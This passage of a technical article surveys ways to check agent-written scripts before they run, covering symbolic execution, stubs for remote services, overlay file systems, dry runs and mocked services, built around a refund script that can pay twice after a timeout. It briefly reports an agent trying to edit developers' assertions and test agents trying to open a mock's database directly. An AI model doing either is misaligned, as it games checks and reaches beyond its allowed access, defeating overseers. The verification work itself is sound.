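If answers can get lost, the retry gives each invoice four outcomes, so a page of 100 invoices has 4^100 paths, about 1.6 × 10^60. The script doesn't limit the number of pages, so the total number of paths is infinite. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni et al., 2016) names loops and function calls as the main sources of path explosion, and a loop that reads a new unknown value on every pass can produce infinitely many paths by itself.

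Every pass through the loop runs the same lines, but the engine can't treat the passes as the same. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* that each further pass adds constraints to the path condition, so KLEE, the engine for C programs, handles it as a new path. In the refund script, the contents of the list `refunded` also depend on which invoices came before.

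### Stopping after a few passes

The simplest remedy is to limit how many times the engine goes round a loop, which is known as bounded unrolling. SaSh stops after three passes by default, unless it knows in advance what the loop runs over, as with `range(2)` on line 10. With a limit of three invoices, one page and two outcomes per invoice, 15 paths remain:

```
no invoices     1
1 invoice       2
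2 invoices      4
3 invoices      8
total          15
```

With four outcomes per invoice, a loop over up to three invoices has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 paths. Nested loops multiply these numbers. If the engine also allows up to three pages, each with one to three invoices, there are 2,955 paths with two outcomes per invoice and 599,845 with four.

The search now misses any harm that needs a fourth invoice. The refund of a negative amount, the double refund and the e-mail address in the chat message all appear with a single invoice, so a limit of three doesn't hide them. It does hide these:

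- Under a rule that a manager must approve any run with more than three refunds, the first violation has four invoices.
- The total passes 2,000 dollars only with 21 invoices or more, and three can account for at most 300 dollars.
- If the service removes refunded invoices from the list, the script leaves some disputes unpaid only when there are at least 101, one more than a page holds.

A reviewer who knew about the 21 invoices could raise the limit to 21, but with four outcomes per invoice, that would give about 6 trillion paths.

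### Merging states and reusing results

State merging combines paths that have reached the same line. Suppose the analysis again keeps a counter, `total`, of the money requested. After one invoice of amount a, where r1 is the reply to the first request, the engine can replace its four states with one:

```
total = total + (0 if a > 50, a if r1 = ok, otherwise 2a)
```

After 100 invoices there is still only one state, and `total` is a sum of 100 such terms. Baldoni and colleagues point out that this merging loses no precision, unlike the joins of abstract interpretation. But the solver now receives all the cases in one formula and has to work through them itself.

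These formulas can grow quickly. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (Trabish, Rinetzky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that counts how many characters at the start of a text belong to a given set. If the text has at most m characters, merging the paths through the loop produces a formula whose size grows in proportion to m. If the program then uses the result in a second call and the engine merges again, the size grows in proportion to m². The paper's method finds paths whose conditions follow a common pattern and describes them with a single statement about every position up to a bound k. When the engine finds no such pattern, it uses ordinary merging.

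According to *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution*, merging can even slow the search, because it makes the solver's queries harder and interferes with the order in which the engine explores paths. One rule of thumb is to merge states that differ only in variables that later branches seldom test. In the original refund script, no branch tests `total`, so merging adds little work for the solver until the final query about the cap. If the agent adds a guard that stops the run at 1,000 dollars, every pass tests the merged sum, and the queries get harder with each pass.

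Merging works well in *SseRex* (2026), an analyser for programs on the Solana blockchain. These programs start with a loop that reads the accounts they will work on. Reading three yes-or-no fields for each of ten accounts would create 2^30 states, about a billion, which differ only in those fields. SseRex merges them when the loop ends. It looks only for this kind of loop and turns merging off unless it finds exactly one, which it usually does.

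An engine can also save work with function summaries. It explores a function once, stores the result as a formula with one case per path, and reuses the formula at every later call. If lines 9 to 16 of the refund script were a function, its summary would have four cases, and the engine wouldn't need to run those lines again for each invoice. However, a summary covers only the paths the engine explored when building it, and 100 invoices with four cases each still leave 4^100 combinations for the solver.

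A loop summary covers any number of passes with one formula. Early methods could handle only loops that change a variable by a fixed amount on each pass, and Baldoni and colleagues list summarising nested loops as an open problem. The refund script is a bad candidate because its loops are nested and contain branches, and each invoice adds a different amount.

### Leaving paths out

The engine can drop paths that the solver finds impossible without missing any possible behavior, and this takes only extra queries. It doesn't help with the refund script, because no invoice affects another and all 4^100 paths are possible. It would help if the billing service listed invoices from the smallest amount to the largest and the engine knew this, because every invoice after the first one over 50 dollars would also be over 50. If the service also answered every request, only 101 of the 2^100 paths would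 remain. If requests could time out, the number of paths would still grow exponentially, because timeouts don't depend on the order of the amounts.

An engine can also drop a path that an earlier one has made redundant. For example, once it shows that one invoice can't break the rule against refunds of 0 dollars or less, it doesn't need to check the others. Some engines derive such facts from failed searches for a violation and attach them to lines of the program as labels. A loop's label must hold after any number of passes, and one way to find it is widening, as in the interval analysis.

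The reviewer can also narrow the search with an assumption. Assuming that the billing service lists at most 20 disputes removes almost all the paths, including every path that breaks the cap. The reviewer may have good grounds for the assumption, but the search can't test it.

### Choosing what to search first

When a search can't finish, its order determines what it finds. If a search of the refund script tries short lists of invoices first, it will have to explore trillions of paths before it reaches a list of 21 invoices. A search that always tries the branch with more refund requests first reaches 21 invoices on its first path, and the solver then finds amounts that add up to more than 2,000 dollars.

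SaSh does something similar before its regular search. At each branch it counts the commands on either side that can destroy data, follows only the side with more of them, and spends at most a third of its time budget on this phase. SaSh used this method to find a bug in debootstrap, a script that installs a basic Debian system. An empty argument made the script delete the folder it was started in. There are 276 lines between the faulty assignment and the `rm` command, including a loop that parses options with a 20-way branch. Three passes through that loop produce 8,000 combinations of options. The regular search hadn't found the bug after an hour, but SaSh found it within 30 seconds with the risk-directed phase.

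The count includes only commands that appear literally in the branch. A branch that only sets a variable to an empty string scores zero, even if a later `rm` uses that variable. The risk-directed phase would then follow the other branch and leave this one to the regular search, which may not reach it.

Chen and colleagues use a language model to choose the targets by marking lines of a C program that look vulnerable. KLEE then steers towards those lines. The search may stay in a loop that contains a marked line, but otherwise it gives priority to paths that leave the loop. Their system found 87 distinct violations, about 24 percent more than EMPC, an earlier method for ordering the search. In the refund script, a model would probably mark both the refund request on line 12 and the chat message on line 19, so the search would be steered both to stay in the loop and to leave it. If the model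 fails to mark a dangerous line, the search may not reach it in time.

### Analysing one function at a time

The engine can also start in the middle of a program and analyse a single function, treating everything from outside it as unknown. Ramos and Engler (2015), in *Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution*, checked more than 20,000 functions from the Linux kernel and two widely used network programs this way, and found 67 bugs. This leaves far fewer paths, but the engine can't use what the rest of the program guarantees. If it analysed lines 9 to 16 of the refund script alone, it would treat `LIMIT` as unknown, even though line 2 sets it to 50, and might report a refund of 900 dollars.

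To avoid such false alarms, under-constrained execution reports an error only if every value that fits the known constraints causes it. Otherwise it assumes that the error doesn't happen and continues. The 900-dollar refund then disappears from the results, but so does the refund of minus 1 dollar, because the amount could also have been 20 and the engine would simply assume that amounts are positive. This method can't check the spending cap or the chat message because they are outside the function.

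### How far real searches get

Lazarek and colleagues measured what SaSh's shortcuts contribute by running three versions of it on the 116 documented bugs:

| Version | Bugs found within 1 second | Most bugs found | Time limit beyond which it found no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcuts | 82 | 97 | 60 seconds |
| Optimistic, without risk-directed search | 98 | 111 | 40 seconds |
| Full system | 97 | 115 | 60 seconds |

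The assumption that commands succeed probably accounts for much of the rise from 97 to 111, but the version without shortcuts also lacked state merging, so the two effects are hard to separate. Risk-directed search added the last four bugs. At one second it made little difference, and the full system found one bug fewer than the version without it. The analysis of eleven of the 61 buggy scripts was still unfinished after a minute, but SaSh had already found the documented bugs in ten of them.

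Proving that nothing is wrong takes longer. Of 119 correct scripts, SaSh finished analyzing 77 within a second, 110 within a minute and 116 within 15 minutes. The other three were unfinished after an hour, which Lazarek and colleagues attribute to their many loops, conditions and file changes. An analysis counts as finished when SaSh has explored every path within its own limits, which include three passes through most loops and no failures outside explicit branches.

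CrossHair finished far less often in Granberry and colleagues' study of Python web applications. It explored every path in only 3.6 percent of the functions and stopped after 25 or more safe paths in another 28.6 percent. It explored every path in about one in twelve of the functions where it completed at least one path and found no violation. The median number of paths per function ranged from 27 to 726 across the 11 applications.

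These numbers are small for the refund script. If the search tried short lists first, 25 paths would cover every case with up to two invoices and four of the 64 cases with three. Even 726 paths would cover only the cases with up to four invoices and some of those with five, while the smallest run that breaks the cap has 21 invoices.

### Why short scripts are easier, and when they aren't

An agent's script usually has one starting point and a single job, and the agent writes many values directly into the code because it already knows them. A script that deletes three named files has no unknown values to branch on. SaSh took between 0.04 and 0.12 seconds to analyze each of the six very short scripts based on commands that Claude ran.

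Length is only a rough guide, though. In the same benchmark, SaSh completed its analysis of a 205-line installation script in 9 seconds but was still working after a minute on a 20-line script that gathers data from servers. Three common features can make a short script as hard to search as a large application:

- Retries multiply the outcomes of every call. With five attempts instead of two, each invoice in the refund script would have seven outcomes, and one page would have about 3 × 10^84 paths.
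- Pagination makes the length of a loop depend on a remote service, so the engine has no natural point at which to stop.
- Argument parsing puts a many-way branch inside a loop, as in debootstrap. A one-off script rarely needs it, because the agent can write the values in directly.

The agent can avoid some of this by fetching the disputes with one script and refunding them with a second that contains their identifiers and amounts. The test on line 9 then has a known result for each invoice. If the second script also doesn't retry and stops at the first error, 100 refunds have only 101 paths, because either they all succeed or the run stops at one of the 100. With the retry there would be 3^100, about 5 × 10^47. The simpler script also can't send a second request for the same invoice, provided the list has no duplicates. But a single timeout would leave the job unfinished, and someone would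 have to find out whether the refund that timed out went through.

### Stating the coverage

A result such as "85 paths explored, no violation found" is hard to interpret, because the reader doesn't know how many paths there are or what the missing ones could do. Granberry and colleagues separate exhausted searches from unfinished ones, and when a function has several postconditions, they count the paths for the one that CrossHair checked least. For a script that someone is about to run, the report should also name the limits of the search and whatever it left out:

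```
rule        sum of requested refunds <= 2000
result      no violation found, search incomplete
covered     all 85 paths with one page of 0 to 3 invoices
            largest possible sum on these paths: 300
stopped by  limit of 3 passes through the invoice loop
left out    4 or more invoices; a second page;
            any error other than a timeout
```

The largest sum is the most useful line here. A manager who knows nothing about paths can compare 300 with the cap of 2,000 and see that the search came nowhere near the dangerous amounts.

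Line coverage, the share of lines that the search has executed, would be misleading for this script. All 19 lines execute on a single path, on which the first request for one invoice times out, the second succeeds, and the next page is empty. Coverage would be 100 percent even if the search had examined only this path, which requests at most 100 dollars.

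## Standing in for external services during analysis

The refund script has four outcomes per invoice only if the billing service either confirms a refund request or lets it time out. The script doesn't show which responses are possible, and an analysis can't follow a request into a service that runs on another company's machines. Somebody has to supply a **stub**, a stand-in for the call that determines which responses the analysis considers. Bailey and Nicholas count this kind of modelling among the core difficulties of symbolic execution, because a poor model leads to false assumptions or missed paths.

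### Three stubs for the list of disputes

Line 5 of the refund script fetches a page of disputed invoices. A reviewer could write its stub in three ways.

A **fixed** stub returns the same data in every analysis, for example one invoice of 30 dollars on page 1 and an empty list on page 2 so that the loop on line 4 ends. If the stub for line 12 also confirms every refund, the script has a single path, which refunds 30 dollars and posts one e-mail address to the chat. Fixed stubs under-approximate the script's behavior, so the reviewer would notice the address but miss the refund of a negative amount, the double refund and the broken spending cap.

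An **unconstrained** stub returns an invoice whose fields are unknowns. All four paths are reachable again, and the solver again finds a refund of minus 1 dollar. This stub over-approximates if it allows every answer the service could give, but that is hard to ensure. For example, if the reviewer declares that the amount is a whole number, the analysis no longer covers an amount that arrives as the text "30.00", which would make the comparison on line 9 fail. An unconstrained stub also allows strange combinations, such as two invoices with the same identifier, which the solver would report as double refunds even if no request timed out.

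A **constrained** stub returns unknowns that satisfy stated conditions. Suppose the billing service publishes a schema, a formal description of its data, in which every amount is above zero. Adding this condition rules out a refund of 0 dollars or less, so the alarm disappears. The number of paths stays the same because the condition excludes some values but no branches.

| Stub | Amount on line 9 | Paths for one invoice | Refund of 0 dollars or less | Approximation |
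|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30 | 1 | Not found | Under |
| Unconstrained | Any whole number | 4 | Found, for example -1 | Over |
| Constrained | Any whole number above 0 | 4 | Ruled out | Over, if the service enforces the schema |

The constrained stub is right only if the service enforces its schema, for example with a database that rejects every row with an amount of 0 or less. If the documentation only describes amounts as positive, the service may still list a credit note, and the analysis will miss a real refund of a negative amount. The stub is then neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, because it leaves out the credit note but includes billion-dollar invoices that the service would never return.

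Some calls can return a fixed answer instead of an unknown. The refund script ignores the result of the chat call on line 19, so a fixed answer there misses only the case in which posting fails. *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a similar rule for writing stubs. A stub must return an unknown if its result can affect the path to the suspect line, and otherwise a default value is enough.

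### State that builds up between calls

The stub for `billing.refund` has so far chosen "ok" or "timeout" afresh at each call, with no memory of earlier calls. The real service remembers. It pays money, it may remove the invoice from the list, and it may refuse a repeated request. A stub without memory therefore causes three problems:

- It can't show how much a customer has received, so the analysis can count requests but not payments.
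- It leaves out answers that depend on an earlier call, such as the refusal that would stop the run before the chat message.
- It allows impossible sequences, such as a list that still contains a refunded invoice when the real service would have removed it.

A stub can keep a record of its own:

```
paid = {}                          # invoice id -> dollars paid out

def refund(id, amount):
    arrived  = unknown_bool()      # did the request reach the service?
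    answered = unknown_bool()      # did the answer come back?
    if arrived:
        paid[id] = paid.get(id, 0) + amount
    if not (arrived and answered):
        raise TimeoutError
```

The reviewer can now check the rule the manager cares about, that `paid[id]` never exceeds the invoice amount. The solver finds a case where the first request pays a 50-dollar invoice but gets no answer, and the second request pays it again. A timeout can now happen before or after the payment, so each invoice has eight outcomes instead of four, and a page of 100 invoices has about 2 × 10^90 paths.

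The same problem arises when the stand-in represents the caller. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small library for reading data streams and a test program that opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. One can prove that this program never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. But the library limits each read to the stream's total length instead of the length remaining, so a caller that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream gets 16 bytes from beyond the end. The proof is correct but misses the bug because the test program never reads twice.

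Lim and colleagues replace such programs with ones that can make any legal sequence of calls to a library, depending on their input. An agent extracts the rules about call order, such as never reading before opening, from the library's code and documentation. They checked these programs by hand for 29 libraries and published them as open challenges, because a prover has to reason about sequences of any length.

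### KLEE and S2E

KLEE, the engine for C programs, needed stubs for the operating system. When a program asks the operating system to open a file whose name is known, KLEE passes the request on. If the name is unknown, KLEE instead runs a model of the call, written in ordinary C, which can return files with unknown contents. Its developers wrote simple models for about 40 system calls and could also make calls fail. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler report in *KLEE* that the resulting tests covered an average of over 90 percent of the lines per program across the 89 GNU core utilities.

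With the fixed list of disputes, line 12 of the refund script has a known identifier and a known amount, so the same rule would send a real refund request.

S2E, a platform that Chipounov, Kuznetsov and Candea presented in 2011, avoids most of the modelling. It runs a program in a virtual machine together with the real operating system, libraries and drivers, and treats values as unknowns only in the part under study. When an unknown reaches the rest of the system, S2E substitutes a concrete value. This works for software that can be installed in the virtual machine, but a company rarely has a copy of its billing provider's service to install.

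### Database models written by an agent

Granberry and colleagues tested whether an agent could write the stubs for large applications. Their 11 Python web applications, which include the chat system Zulip, together have 1,156,044 lines of code and store their data in databases. The code accesses the database through a library that presents each row as a Python object. CrossHair can't follow these calls because the database can't process the symbolic values that CrossHair uses for unknown inputs.

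Granberry and colleagues considered the same three kinds of stub and chose the constrained one. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 reads each application's data definitions to find the conditions that the database enforces on every stored row, then writes stubs that return unknowns that satisfy those conditions. Many functions also receive database objects as arguments. For each object, a plug-in creates an empty one and sets each field to an unknown when the code first reads it, a technique called lazy initialization.

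The plug-in also takes limits from validators and forms, which are weaker evidence than the database's own conditions. Django, one of the two libraries in the study, doesn't run validators when it saves a record, so an import script could have stored a row that breaks them. The analysis would exclude that row and miss any bug it causes. The stubs keep repeated queries on one path consistent but don't otherwise model changes to the database's contents.

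To measure the effect of the model, the researchers ran CrossHair on the same 5,406 functions and contracts in three environments:

| Environment | Functions executed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 4.5% |
| Web framework started | 1,595 | 29.5% |
| Framework, stubs and plug-in | 4,394 | 81% |

The second row represents set-up code that a developer would write once per project. The 81 percent is generous because a function counts as executed if CrossHair completes one path or reports a violation, and most of the reported violations were false alarms.

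For each suspected bug, the agent then wrote a test that ran the real application without stubs. These tests reproduced 1,050 bugs, of which CrossHair had found 221. The agent had noticed the other 829 while writing contracts, before any symbolic execution. For comparison, Granberry and colleagues had the same language model look for bugs by reading the code. This approach led to 1,824 reproduced bugs at an estimated cost of about $1,640, compared with at least $2,821 for the pipeline. But it missed 312 of the bugs the pipeline found, including 73 that CrossHair found.

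The solver is better at finding bugs caused by unusual inputs. For example, Zulip accepted passwords of any length and passed them to a library that fails above 100 characters, which caused a server error. Neither the agent writing contracts nor the model reading the code had noticed this. CrossHair found 45 such bugs, 26 of them in functions that ran only with the full environment. The model reading the code was better at finding wrong results, which made up 57 percent of the bugs it found and 30 percent of those the pipeline found.

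A reproduced bug isn't always one that a developer would fix. One of the researchers rated 50 bugs from each method without knowing which method had found them, and judged 72 percent of the pipeline's and 70 percent of the comparison's to be real. Bugs that a test could trigger through the running application were judged real much more often than those that appeared only when the test called a function directly, where just 4 of 18 seemed real. The study covers only databases, though Granberry and colleagues suggest that the technique could extend to web requests, which the refund script would need.

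### Checking the models

Most recent systems check their stubs for false alarms by running the solver's input on the real code.

SAILOR, by Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, has a language model write stubs and starting conditions for KLEE and revise them when compilation or the search fails. In ten C and C++ projects, KLEE reported 1,345 memory errors, but only 421 caused a crash in the unmodified code. None of the 12 errors reported in the database SQLite did, because the functions need an open database with a valid structure. A program builds that structure through earlier calls, and the solver's values didn't form one.

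SAILOR found 379 distinct bugs, while an agent that explored the code without a solver found 12. This is the reverse of the result for Python web applications. Memory errors in C depend on exact sizes and offsets, which a solver handles well. The comparison was also uneven, because SAILOR had a static analyser's list of 87,385 suspicious locations to check and the agent had no such list.

Two other systems use similar checks:

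- Gordian, which Bouras and Mechtaev (2026), in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, present, has a language model write simpler substitutes for code that defeats the solver, such as trigonometric functions. It runs every resulting input on the original program.
- BMC-Agent, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, describe, checks C functions up to a fixed number of steps, with contracts as stubs for the functions they call. When it finds a violation, it repeats the check with the real functions in place of the stubs, and then asks whether any caller could supply those inputs.

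Such checks can't reveal a miss, because a stub that leaves out the harmful answer gives them nothing to run. Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026), in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, therefore add a check in the other direction. Their example is a C function that should turn any 16-bit number into one between 0 and 10, but that returns -10 for the input -32768, because the positive counterpart doesn't fit in 16 bits. The agent starts with a stub that can return anything and narrows it after each false alarm:

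```
stub can return                         alarm                    real result
1. any 16-bit number                    input 0, returns -67     0
2. -10 to 10                            input 0, returns -4      0
3. 0 to 10, or -10                      input 0, returns -10     0
4. 0 to 10, or -10 for input -32768     input -32768,            -10

returns -10
```

The fourth alarm points to a real bug. Before the system accepts a narrower stub, a solver-based verifier searches for an input that makes the real function return a value the stub excludes. If the agent had proposed "0 to 10" at the fourth step, that stub would have hidden the bug, but the verifier should have found -32768 and rejected it.

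In a trial on three old bugs from curl and libuv, the agent's models let the verifier find all three, and running the inputs on the real code prevented 11 false reports. The agent also tried to edit the developers' assertions, so the researchers restricted what it could change.

Their system also rejects a clean result if no run reaches the end of the analysis, which happens when the conditions in the stubs contradict each other. The refund script needs a stricter test, and the reviewer should confirm that at least one path reaches line 12. If a stub wrongly allowed only amounts above 50 dollars, the script would skip every invoice and finish normally, and every rule about refunds would hold.

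### When the service's code is unavailable

The search for excluded answers requires the real function, and Shanmuganathan and colleagues acknowledge that the check may be infeasible when the function's code is unavailable. This is usually the case when a script calls a remote service.

*AutoStub* (Mächtle, Loose and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the stub from examples. It runs a function on random inputs and uses genetic programming, which evolves formulas by mutation and selection, to find one that reproduces the outputs. Of the formulas it evolved for 273 Java library functions, 55 percent were right on more than 90 percent of new inputs. But a formula can score well on this measure and still fail on the input that matters. For example, Java's `isNaN` function returns true only for the special value "not a number", so a formula that always returned false would score well. The method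 also works only for functions that keep no state between calls, and running `billing.refund` on random inputs would be unsafe.

Reading past disputes is safer. One credit note in the billing records would disprove "amounts above zero", but finding none wouldn't prove it. With the corrected test on line 9, the result doesn't depend on the schema. The script can't test whether a request that timed out has moved money, because it never receives that information. Unless the provider documents how it treats repeated requests, the stub has to allow for both possibilities.

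## Running the script in a mocked environment

A stub inside a symbolic engine helps the engine analyze a call it can't follow. A mocked run involves no such analysis, and a manager can read its log without knowing about solvers. But the log covers only one path, which depends on the data and responses someone chose for the run.

### The procedure

A mocked run has seven steps:

1. Copy the state that the script will read, such as the current disputes.
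2. Isolate the run, so that file changes go to a separate place and no request leaves the machine.
3. Replace each service with an imitation that holds the copied state.
4. Run the script.
5. Record every file change and every request, with its arguments.
6. Show the record to a reviewer.
7. Commit the changes or discard them.

For the refund script, the first step is to copy data from the real billing service with a read-only request. The copy contains customers' e-mail addresses, so the log of the run will too. Replacing them with invented addresses avoids this but hides oddities in the real data, such as an invoice with no address.

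The services are easy to replace here because the script reaches them only through the `tools` module, which the reviewer can swap for another module with the same functions. A script that opens its own network connections is harder to observe because it usually encrypts its requests. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a proposed shell that takes instructions in plain language, would let scripts reach outside services only through a few accepted tools, such as `curl` or Python's requests library, whose arguments the system can read.

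The mocked run has already produced the new files, so committing them in the last step only requires copying them. To commit a refund, the reviewer has to run the script again so that it sends a real request to the service.

### Overlay file systems

An **overlay file system** shows a program two layers of files as if they were one. The lower layer holds the real files, which stay unchanged, and the upper layer starts empty. When the script opens a file, the operating system looks in the upper layer first and then in the lower one. When the script changes a file, the system saves the new version in the upper layer. When the script deletes a file, the system puts a marker in the upper layer that hides the real one. The script sees its own changes as usual, and after the run the upper layer contains only those changes.

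*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents `try`, a Linux command that runs any program this way. One of its examples is a clean-up script of the kind a language model might suggest, with the same fault as the Steam updater. If the reviewer starts the script under `try` in a way that triggers the fault, the output lists `/home` and `/etc` as deleted and asks whether to apply the changes. Unlike SaSh, `try` needs no specification of `rm`, because it records what programs do when they run. But it gives this warning only if the reviewer starts the script that way, whereas SaSh finds the fault without being told how the script will start.

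Lamprou and colleagues tested `try` on five scripts that ChatGPT wrote, for tasks such as compressing 10,000 files. With `try`, the scripts took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as in an ordinary run, and the committed files were identical.

`try` has three limits that matter to a reviewer. First, it leaves the network on unless the user switches it off, so a refund request sent under `try` would reach the real billing service. Second, the script appears to run as the administrator, which lets it write to protected files, so a script that would stop with "permission denied" in a real run can finish in the mocked one. Third, `try` guards against accidents but is not designed to contain a program that tries to escape.

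The list of changes can also be too long to read. Lamprou and colleagues added a module that has a language model summarise it, starting with the most important changes. People who used `try` often discarded a run because it had written outside the expected folder or changed far more files than expected. The number of changes alone would probably have warned the developer whose test-folder clean-up also deleted live files.

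Gyawali and colleagues point out that other programs can't see changes held in an overlay until the user commits them, and that the user can't undo them after that. They propose an **inverse overlay**, which changes the real files immediately and keeps the old versions in a separate layer, so that the user can restore them days later. This helps users recover from mistakes they notice late, but it doesn't predict what a script will do, and other programs work with the wrong files until someone notices the mistake. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements.

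Files can also change during the review. Suppose a script deletes every file that isn't listed in `keep.txt`, and a colleague adds a name to `keep.txt` before the reviewer commits the recorded deletions. The commit will still delete the newly listed file.

*hS* (Liargkovas, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has a rule that would prevent this. It uses overlays to speed up shell scripts by starting later commands before earlier ones have finished, and on 49 real scripts it was on average 2.6 times as fast as the ordinary shell. It traces every path that a command reads, and keeps the command's result only if no earlier command has changed any of those paths. Otherwise it discards the result and runs the command again. A failed attempt to open a missing file also counts as a read, because the result could change if the file appeared. A review tool could apply the same rule to changes by other people,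 and run the script again if `keep.txt` is different at the time of the commit.

hS can't hold back a network request. It blocks the request, marks the command as unsafe and later runs it once for real, which is correct for a system that only wants speed but no help to a reviewer.

### Dry-run modes

Some tools can report what they would do without doing it. This has an advantage over a mock because the report comes from the tool itself, and sometimes from the real service.

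For local commands, an overlay gives nearly the same information as a built-in dry run. Lamprou and colleagues compared the dry runs of five commands, including `git clean` and the copying tool `rsync`, with real runs whose effects `try` then discarded. The reports agreed except that `try` listed a renamed file as one deletion and one creation, and `rsync` left effects out of its log file during a dry run. The built-in dry runs averaged 0.03 seconds and `try` averaged 0.26. An overlay also works for commands such as `find`, which can delete files but has no dry run.

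Dry runs are more valuable for remote systems, where an overlay has no effect. Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from a written description, has a `plan` command that reads the current state of the resources from the cloud provider, compares it with the description and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. Terraform works out these changes itself, so the provider can still reject them later, for example because the account has reached a quota. Terraform can also save a plan and apply it later, but the apply fails if Terraform's own record of the resources has changed in the meantime. This is a narrower version of the check in hS.

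The `kubectl` command, which controls the Kubernetes system for running applications across many machines, has two dry-run modes. With `--dry-run=client`, it prints the request it would send without sending it. With `--dry-run=server`, it sends the request, and the real server checks permissions and validity as usual but doesn't store the result. The second mode catches requests that the server would refuse, but it doesn't show later effects, such as Kubernetes starting new copies of an application, because those begin only after the server stores the request.

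A dry run covers one command at a time, so it doesn't include the effects of earlier commands in the script. If the first command creates a Kubernetes namespace (a named area for a project) and the second puts something in it, a server dry run of the second fails because the namespace doesn't exist. For files, `try` can run a command on top of an earlier command's uncommitted changes.

The PocketOS deletion was a single request, so a dry run could have helped. If Railway's interface had offered one that returned the volume's name and environment, anyone reading the response would have seen that the volume was in production.

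### Imitation services, by how much they know

Most services have no dry-run mode, and the reviewer needs an imitation. The options differ in how much they know about the real service.

A **schema-based mock** models only the format of the responses. Tools such as Prism generate one from a formal description of the interface. For a payment service, it approves every request that has the right format, whatever the amount or the card, so it would confirm every refund in the refund script.

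A **record-and-replay** tool stores real requests with their answers and returns the answer to the closest match. It is accurate for requests it has recorded but cannot work out an answer to any other.

A **stateful emulator** updates its data with each request, so a refunded invoice can disappear from the list of disputes. Developers can write one by hand or have a program derive its rules from recorded traffic.

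A **language model** can answer each request as it arrives, using whatever it has received about the service, such as source code or documentation. (A model can also predict a run without anything being executed, which is a different technique.)

Zhang (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested three of the four kinds on 14 pairs of a calling program and a service it depends on. In each of 110 scenarios, the real service and the imitation received the same short sequence of requests. The imitation passed if its answers matched the real ones in status codes, structure, and the values the caller relies on. Fixed rules decided the clear cases, and two other language models, which had to agree, judged most of the rest.

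| Imitation | Structure matched | Values matched too |
|---|---|---|
| Record and replay | 11% | 0% |
| Emulator with rules derived from traffic | 13% | 1% |
| Language model without the service's source | 33% | 18% |
| Language model with the service's source | 99% | 93% |

One of the payment services declines any charge above $100. Record and replay approved a charge of $100.01 because its recordings contained no declined payments. The model that had the source code applied the limit and declined the charge. Its remaining errors were small, such as a currency conversion that was off by a fraction of a cent.

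The gap between the first two rows and the last is partly due to the set-up. Zhang chose scenarios with errors and edge cases that the recorded traffic lacked, and the recordings for two of the three systems contained no answer texts to replay. A stronger replay method that received real answers still matched only 7 percent. Zhang also notes that emulators built from recordings can be highly accurate when the recordings are complete and the new requests resemble them. The figures therefore apply to unusual requests, which are the ones that matter to a reviewer looking for harm.

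The third row is probably the one that fits the refund script, since the billing provider's source code is seldom available. Two stronger models fixed only 11 of 90 scenarios that the original model failed without the source. Showing the original model one example answer for each kind of request raised the share of matching values from 18 to 40 percent. A reviewer can safely get an example for `list_disputed`, but an example for `refund` has to come from a refund that someone has already made.

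Zhang's measure ignores how long a service takes to answer, so even the 93 percent figure leaves out the case that matters most here, in which the service does its work but the answer gets lost.

### Checking a mock against the real service

Developers who write an emulator by hand can check it against the real service. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLAWSBENCH* for mocks of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack, which they built to test agents on office work. They sent 169 requests to real accounts, stored the responses and compared the mocks' responses with them at every level of nesting. They found and fixed 11 recurring classes of bug in the mocks, and also found 65 quirks of the real interfaces.

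Three of the classes would affect the refund script:

- A mock returned a field with an empty value where the real service leaves the field out. If an invoice has no e-mail address, the mocked run posts "None: $50" to the chat. In the real run, `inv["email"]` on line 13 raises an error immediately after line 12 has made the refund, and the script stops.
- A mock's lists contained too much detail. If the real `list_disputed` returns only identifiers and amounts, the script stops at the same point on the first refund.
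- A request changed the mock's data differently from the real service's. For example, a mock might keep refunded invoices on the list when the real service removes them.

These comparisons have to be repeated, because a mock that nobody updates will stop matching the service as it changes. Li and colleagues captured their examples within two weeks of the experiments. Their mocks cover 189 of the 248 methods in the real interfaces and have two known differences from the real service.

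An emulator with its own database also lets the reviewer see what a script changed, much as an overlay shows the difference between old and new files. Li and colleagues save the database before a run and examine it again afterwards. The script must not be able to open that database directly, though. Some of the agents in their tests tried to, and file permissions stopped them.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes mocked runs at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank that uses AI agents for customer support. Simulated customers talk to an agent, and a simulator answers its calls to any tool that changes something. Tools that only read, such as help-page search, can stay live. The runs were useful for comparing versions of an agent. Failure scores in simulation and in production had a correlation of 0.74, which is encouraging but based on only four versions.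 Versions that did well in simulation then went to a live trial with some customers.

A script that runs once has no such trial. The double refund also depends on the behavior, latency, state and side effects of the systems behind the tools, all of which Alcobaça and colleagues say the simulation leaves untested.

### Finding the double refund

Suppose the mock again holds three disputes, for 20, 50 and 80 dollars:

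```
LOSE = None                 # number of the call whose answer gets lost
log, paid = [], {}

def answer(call, result=None):
    log.append(call)
    if len(log) == LOSE:
        raise TimeoutError
    return result

def list_disputed(page, per_page):
    start = (page - 1) * per_page
    return answer(f"list page {page}", disputes[start:start + per_page])

def refund(id, amount):
    paid[id] = paid.get(id, 0) + amount
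    return answer(f"refund {id} ${amount}")

def post(channel, text):
    return answer(f"post to {channel}: {text}")
```

With `LOSE` set to `None`, the mock responds to every request. The log has five entries: the first page, the two refunds, the empty second page and the chat message. As before, the retry never runs, so the reviewer could repeat this test with a thousand different invoices and never see a double refund.

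The reviewer can then lose one answer at a time by setting `LOSE` to each number from 1 to 5:

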